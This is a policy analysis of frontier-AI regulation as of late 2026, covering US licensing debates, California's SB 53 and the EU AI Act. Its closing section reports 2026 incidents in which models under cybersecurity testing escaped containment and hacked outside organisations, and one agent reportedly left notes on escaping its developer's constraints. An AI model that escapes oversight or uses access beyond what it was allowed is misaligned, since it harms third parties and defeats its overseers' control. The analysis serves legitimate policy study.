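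In December the companies accepted dates for some of these promises: the end of 2026 for hiring an auditor and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no date for finishing an audit, and the commitments are still voluntary. The administration was firmer about security incidents. In October its AI task force told companies that they must report and fix them, but it specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

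Critics reply that the government already runs a licensing system without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and has decided when the public may use it. The Center considers a review voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes a company for refusing its requests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst kind of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed test. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would at least know what it has to prove and where it can appeal.

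Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an administration gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. In the second, it delays a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. Without a public list of trusted partners or published criteria, even an honest government could not easily prove that its choices were fair.

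Other critics worry mainly about delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Before the order, Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, objected that the administration was rebuilding a system like the one it had abolished in January 2025, possibly in a more intrusive form. The delays so far have been short. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 received clearance 12 days after its limited preview began. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after Mythos 5.1, and a separate 30-day review would have taken more than 40% of that time. The delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer ran its own tests.

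Uncertainty also burdens companies, which can plan around a fixed review period, even a long one, much more easily than around a letter that may arrive without warning. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that changes in White House policy had left some people in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-era regulation.

Some of those who object to the June order want the government to have more formal power. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them. The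 Just Security article calls the order's benchmark a sturdy foundation but argues that the government should make the review mandatory.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a broader law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training as well as release. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would apply earlier in a model's development than the executive order does, so they could also reduce the risks from developers using their own models internally. But large companies can handle resident evaluators and long waits more easily than small ones, so the law could protect established developers from competition.

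OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.6 request was more limited. It cooperated with the government on that launch and tried to shorten the delay, but did not use the request to call for a general government power to block models.

A mandatory system would probably need a new law, since courts are wary of agencies that claim major powers under old statutes. It would also have to respect freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The free speech issue matters most when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Review before release is more useful for these models than for hosted ones because publication is hard to undo, but blocking publication is also the step most likely to be challenged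 as censorship.

Several bills deal with parts of the problem. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the government's powers over such models. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for an order like the 12 June order, but would not by itself create a safety test or a threshold for using it.

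At the end of September, Duball said Congress was at an impasse, with Trump opposed to federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson calling consensus "elusive". State legislatures have moved faster, and California already requires large developers to publish reports on new and substantially modified frontier models.

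## California's SB 53: published reports for new and substantially modified models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state, but it does not give the state power to stop a release.

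In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits several of that bill's requirements, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a new policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out a "trust but verify" approach.

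### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

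Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. GPT-4o's flattery, Claude Code's lost reasoning and one pharmacy customer's overdose would not qualify.

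### What each duty requires

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify a material change |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
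| Incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | At all times |

In its framework, a large developer explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies in that case, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must follow this framework.

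A transparency report includes basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information satisfies the reporting requirement.

The report is due when the developer makes the model available to a third party for use. Offering Mythos 5.2 to a few approved organisations would count, but giving it to METR mainly for evaluation would not. Use by the developer's own staff does not count either. Anthropic, however, considers its own use of its models the more likely route to a catastrophe from misalignment. For internal use, large developers send confidential summaries of their risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services.

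Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

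Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees. An engineer on another team who notices a falsified safety result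 has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also produce transparency and incident reports, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

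### What the law leaves out

SB 53 does not require approval before release. A developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so officials may have no time to read the report beforehand.

Large developers must summarise the assessments that their own frameworks call for, but the law does not specify a method, a passing score or an outside examiner. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

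SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation, since only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Victims keep their existing claims, and a developer's published framework could help support one. If the developer promised a test and skipped it, a victim could use the promise as evidence of carelessness, but would still have to prove that skipping the test caused the injury.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

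The Act does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report for such modifications, but they do not have to publish a framework, so they need not explain how they decide.

The definition of training compute mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with "other material modifications", which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of further training. However, the Act defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", and calls for courts to interpret its provisions liberally. That leaves some room to argue that changes to the software around the weights also count as modifications.

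A new round of post-training is the clearest candidate for a substantial modification because it changes the weights, but a developer might reasonably decide that some rounds are too minor to count. Suppose SB 53 had been in force when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the model was above the compute threshold. The update made the model flatter people, but there is no sign that it made a biological weapon easier to build. If OpenAI's framework judged modifications by their effect on catastrophic risk, the update would probably not have required a report. Even if a report had been required, it would not have had to mention the flattery, because the required risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks.

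A changed system prompt would rarely count as a substantial modification. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code made answers shorter and slightly worse, but it didn't change the weights or add a dangerous ability. A prompt that told an agent to break into computer systems without asking for confirmation would have a stronger case for counting. If Anthropic removed the biology classifiers, a type of safety filter, from Fable 5.2, the public would gain abilities that the company now reserves for approved users, but a framework based only on weights would treat the model as unchanged.

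**A longer reasoning setting** is the most difficult of the three. It can make the model more capable without changing the weights or adding training compute. Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a virology test as dangerous. Its model scores 40% at the standard setting, but 55% at a longer setting added three months after release. The original report would then be misleading about what the public can use. A new report would serve the Act's purpose, but the developer could argue that the model is the same. Testing at the longest setting before release would avoid the dispute.

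A better rule would depend on the effects of a change rather than on which layer of the system changed. A developer could promise a new report whenever a change to the weights, prompt, filters or settings might take the model past a capability threshold or weaken a safeguard that the last report relied on. SB 53 allows developers to adopt such a rule but does not require it.

### Which training counts towards the threshold

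In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also considered most public estimates of Claude's training compute too high. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training.

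SB 53's frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that takes 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations to pre-train and 0.2 × 10²⁶ to post-train is below the threshold at release. If an update takes another 0.15 × 10²⁶, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the updated version is a frontier model. Computing used to answer customers' questions does not count toward the total.

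Other cases are less clear. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the Act does not specify whether the larger model's training counts towards the small model's total. On a literal reading, it probably does not count. A company might also take another developer's published model, trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and add 0.2 × 10²⁶ of its own. The model's total is above the threshold, but the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and this company used only a small part of the total.

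Almost none of the Act's duties apply to a Claude model below the threshold. The Act requires the framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries and incident reports only for frontier models, though it encourages developers to report incidents with other models. The main exception is whistleblower protection, whose definitions refer to foundation models of any size. A covered employee of a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from a smaller model.

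Anthropic probably has some models below the threshold, since Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models but not all. A commenter on the forum post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above it, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. Anthropic already publishes system cards for its major models, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that any document is missing. But if a Claude model is below the threshold, Anthropic could release it without a card and without breaching SB 53.

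The threshold also treats developers unevenly. Our World in Data cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than nine times the threshold. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whom the law covers. Coverage will become more uneven as training methods improve. If a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and developers learn to train it three times as efficiently, an equally dangerous successor will need exactly 10²⁶ and will be exempt, because the law covers only models above that figure.

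Legislators expected the definition to become outdated. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend updates after considering factors including whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but changing the definition will require a new law.

The alternatives to a compute threshold also have weaknesses. A Michigan bill described in the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year and have put at least $5 million into one model. A developer with many efficient models would find that test harder to escape, though the cost per model also falls as methods improve. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It is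 a closer measure of ability than compute, but it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Testing for dangerous abilities would be the most direct approach, but a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model.

### The first year

Developers' frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries that anonymise and combine details of the incidents it has reviewed. The public therefore had no official count of incident reports during the law's first year. Enforcement should be easier to follow, because the attorney general must go to court to obtain a penalty.

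The law defines an incident so narrowly that the state soon concluded that a hack by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the order came two years after Newsom rejected tougher legislation.

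The recommendations that followed on 18 November go much further than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown.

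Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and the more aggressive SB 27, which would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. Congress could still block some of this legislation. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate model development.

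New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois had enacted its law by October 2026, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three states' laws. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Reason Foundation warns that compliance will become harder if more states adopt their own definitions of a frontier developer, and suggests that states follow shared national and international standards.

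### Evidence for later rules, or standards written by companies

The best argument for SB 53 is that it produces information legislators need. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring disclosure lets legislators act before anyone knows which detailed rules would work. If several companies' reports showed the same safeguard failing, for example, legislators would have a good reason to require a better one. Mandatory reports also make companies easier to compare, and the legislature had found voluntary reporting too inconsistent.

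The argument depends on someone being able to check the reports, but the Act gives the state no power to inspect a model or repeat a developer's tests. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and urge California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They leave open how much detail a framework should contain, though a vague one gives an auditor little to check. They disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and that one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Those moves are a reason to want other assessments of the law, though they don't refute the report's arguments.

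Critics object that companies write the standards by which the state judges them. A large developer chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and definition of "substantially modified". Because it can be penalized for breaking its framework, it also has a reason to promise less. For example, it could replace a commitment to two outside biology evaluations before every release with a commitment to seek outside advice "where appropriate", which it could almost never clearly break.

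SB 53 limits this problem by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and by requiring a company that weakens its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it. But the company has 30 days to publish, so it could release a model under the weaker rules before the public learns of them.

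## The EU AI Act: when a changed model must be assessed again

SB 53 lets each developer decide when a changed model needs a new report. The European Union's AI Act instead gives developers duties that last for the whole life of a model, so a change can call for a new risk assessment even if it doesn't produce a "new" model.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but most of the practical detail is in two other documents. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains which companies and models the rules cover. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The second document is a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, though they may choose another.

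### Which duties apply to which models

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only do a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. It is usually the developer and can be based anywhere in the world.

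Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation up to date for regulators, and give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first duty unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these models if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Claude model whose training took an amount between the two thresholds is therefore subject to the stricter part of the AI Act but not to most of SB 53.

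Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests, but it must supply evidence. It cannot base this argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with dangerous abilities poses a systemic risk even when a filter blocks those abilities.

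Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same provider, so GPT-4o and its five updates would count as one model. A drawback of this reading is that providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, and this extension also applies to later updates by the same provider. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT nearly 18 months before that deadline.

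### One model, from training to release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company that signs it has to do at each stage. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose an invented company, Larch, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to release it in the EU on 1 March 2027.

During training, Larch runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. At least two weeks before release, it must finalise its safety framework, which describes how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It then completes a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

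Larch must always assess four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also consider other risks, including risks to public mental health, which SB 53 leaves out. For each of the four, Larch defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows a safety margin. If Larch treats a score of 50% on a virology test as dangerous and its model scores 40%, Larch itself decides whether a margin of ten points is enough.

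Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. Larch has to give them enough time and suitable access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Larch can go without outside evaluators only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if Larch searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a company that doesn't want outside evaluation has little reason to make its call attractive.

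Larch records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report includes the system prompt, the test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer valid. If a developer states those conditions precisely, the AI Office can hold the developer to them later. Anthropic's decision on the biology threshold for Mythos 5.2 lacked a precise statement of this kind.

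The AI Office must have the report by the day of release, but does not have to approve it. If the Office considers Larch to be acting in good faith, Larch can send a shorter interim report at once and the full one within 15 business days, by 22 March. By then the model could have been in public use for three weeks.

### What requires an update

Larch must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the risks being acceptable. The Code's examples include:

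- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading, or much better test methods.

If Larch needs a new assessment because of a change it made deliberately, it must complete a full assessment and update the report before customers get the change. For other events, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both. Larch can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

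In June, Larch wants to offer a longer reasoning setting that raises the virology score to 55%. Under SB 53, it could argue that the model was the same. The Code makes that argument much harder, because it lists using more computing power to answer as a possible reason for an update, and the score exceeds Larch's own danger level. But Larch has five business days after approving the updated report internally to give it to the AI Office, so customers may still get the new setting first.

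The same test gives mixed results for the earlier cases. Anthropic would have to reassess Fable 5.2 before removing its biology classifiers, because the case for releasing the model publicly relies on them. The length limit in Claude Code would not require an update, since slightly worse code does not create a systemic risk. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is harder to judge. It involved further post-training, and a company that had identified mental health as a systemic risk would have had to consider its effect. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it might have concluded in good faith that nothing relevant had changed.

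Even without such an event, Larch must send an updated report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk identified. Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

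Incident reports have separate deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it results in death or injury. Lawyers still dispute what else counts as a serious incident, especially during testing.

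### Models judged as safe as an earlier one

Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones, and running a full set of outside tests on each would add little. The Code therefore allows a company to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or one that has passed a full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

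The new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if three conditions hold. First, the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, no other known difference, such as a weaker safeguard, would materially increase the risk.

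The company must still assess such a model before release, but it does not need outside evaluators for that risk. Most new flagship models would not qualify for this exemption. Mythos 5.2, for example, was clearly better at cybersecurity than Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could hardly call it similarly safe with respect to cyberattacks.

Small increases could add up, however. If each of ten successive models scores one percentage point higher on Larch's virology test than the last, and each becomes the reference for the next, the score rises from 40% to 50% without any single comparison looking alarming. Larch should notice in its own assessment when the score reaches the danger level, but none of the ten models would have needed outside testing. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find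 another or complete the steps it skipped.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Other companies can also change a model, for example by fine-tuning published weights. According to the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

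The threshold for anyone who modifies Larch's model is 10²⁵, a third of the original model's 3 × 10²⁵. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold for models with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The table shows both tests.

| Operations used for fine-tuning | Share of the original training | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
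|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.3% | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 16.7% | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the result depends on what Larch has disclosed. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁴ operations and later with another 1.2 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider in the second round. Two rounds of 6 × 10²⁴ are less clear, because each uses 20% of the original compute, together they use 40%, and the guidelines do not specify whether to add them.

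A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document its own changes and training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, as Larch's does, the company takes on extra duties, including notifying the Commission and assessing the risks. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to make a company the provider, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A pharmacy that only writes a system prompt uses no training compute, so it would not become the model's provider.

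The test is weakest for dangerous modifications that need little computing power. Someone could fine-tune a published model to stop refusing requests about weapons with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant. The Code also makes the original developer partly responsible by requiring safeguards that are robust enough against such fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. That makes sense, because only the original developer can decide not to publish the weights.

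### The position in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta must still show that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce their fines if they have.

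The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests were sent on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. On 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes the statement in full.

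In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests in the summer and hacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since then. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Any case will have to address the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing.

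The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, did not delay these powers, and the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, also reports a new ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

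### Is the burden justified?

Critics of the Code can point to how much work it requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, believes the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, though it sees this as an improvement. Twenty business days for evaluation is also long for a company that releases new models as often as Anthropic does.

But much of the work is not new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the Code with leading companies' public documents and collected existing commitments relevant to its measures. The comparison shows that the measures are familiar, but it is weaker evidence that they take little work, because companies may not keep their written commitments. The Code also reduces the work by letting companies reuse old assessments, cover related models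 in one report and, if they are small, provide less detail.

Computing power is a poor measure of risk, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". For example, a developer might use a very large model to generate private training data, using 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and then train a small model on that data with another 6 × 10²⁴. The small model's total is 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, because under the guidelines it includes generating the data but not training the large model. SB 53 does not settle how to treat this case.

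The Act treats a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute, and the Commission can designate models with an equivalent impact. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, whereas California needs a new law to change its own. But unless the Commission adds other criteria, developers have to notify it only when a model passes a compute threshold, so officials may have to discover a small but dangerous model themselves.

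The confidentiality of Model Reports is harder to defend. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies need not publish even a summary for models that count as similarly safe. Secrecy allows companies to give the AI Office unredacted test results and safeguard details that would help attackers. However, it also prevents outside researchers from checking the argument for release, and deprives injured people of useful evidence when they seek compensation, which they must do under other laws.

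The public therefore depends on the AI Office to read the reports critically. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In November a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, including their compute figures and test results. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

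## The July 2026 test incidents: liability for harm done before release

Many of the duties in SB 53 and the EU AI Act depend on a model's release. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached third parties' computer systems. The people and companies affected had bought nothing from the testers and had not agreed to take part, so the claims an injured customer would usually bring are poorly suited to their situation.

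### Who was affected, and when

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the contractor Irregular | AISI, using models from several developers |
| Dates of the activity | Under way by 9 July; breach of Hugging Face from about 11 July | Earliest incident in April | 25 to 28 July |
| Discovery | By Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July | 23 and 24 July | 28 July |
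| Disclosure by the tester | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Affected | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Three organisations | GitHub, and people connected with a software project there |

Most of these dates come from the testers' own disclosures: OpenAI (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. The start dates for OpenAI's incident come from LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and a legal commentary on Mondaq. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, but about two and a half according to the state of California.

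The known losses are mostly cleanup costs. Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and went to law enforcement, according to Cameron in *The five-day gap*. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. AISI found no resulting harm, so anyone who sued AISI would have little to claim.

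The number of affected parties later grew, and Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models. A victim that never learns of an intrusion cannot sue over it, so compensation depends partly on whether the tester is willing to search its own records.

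### Which claims a victim could bring

Negligence looks like the strongest basis for liability. OpenAI switched off safety classifiers and ran models with hacking abilities in an environment that failed to contain them. The Mondaq commentary argues that this begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care, particularly because the harm fell on an outsider. OpenAI may also have had warnings. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems. If the relevant staff knew of this, OpenAI would struggle to call an escape unforeseeable.

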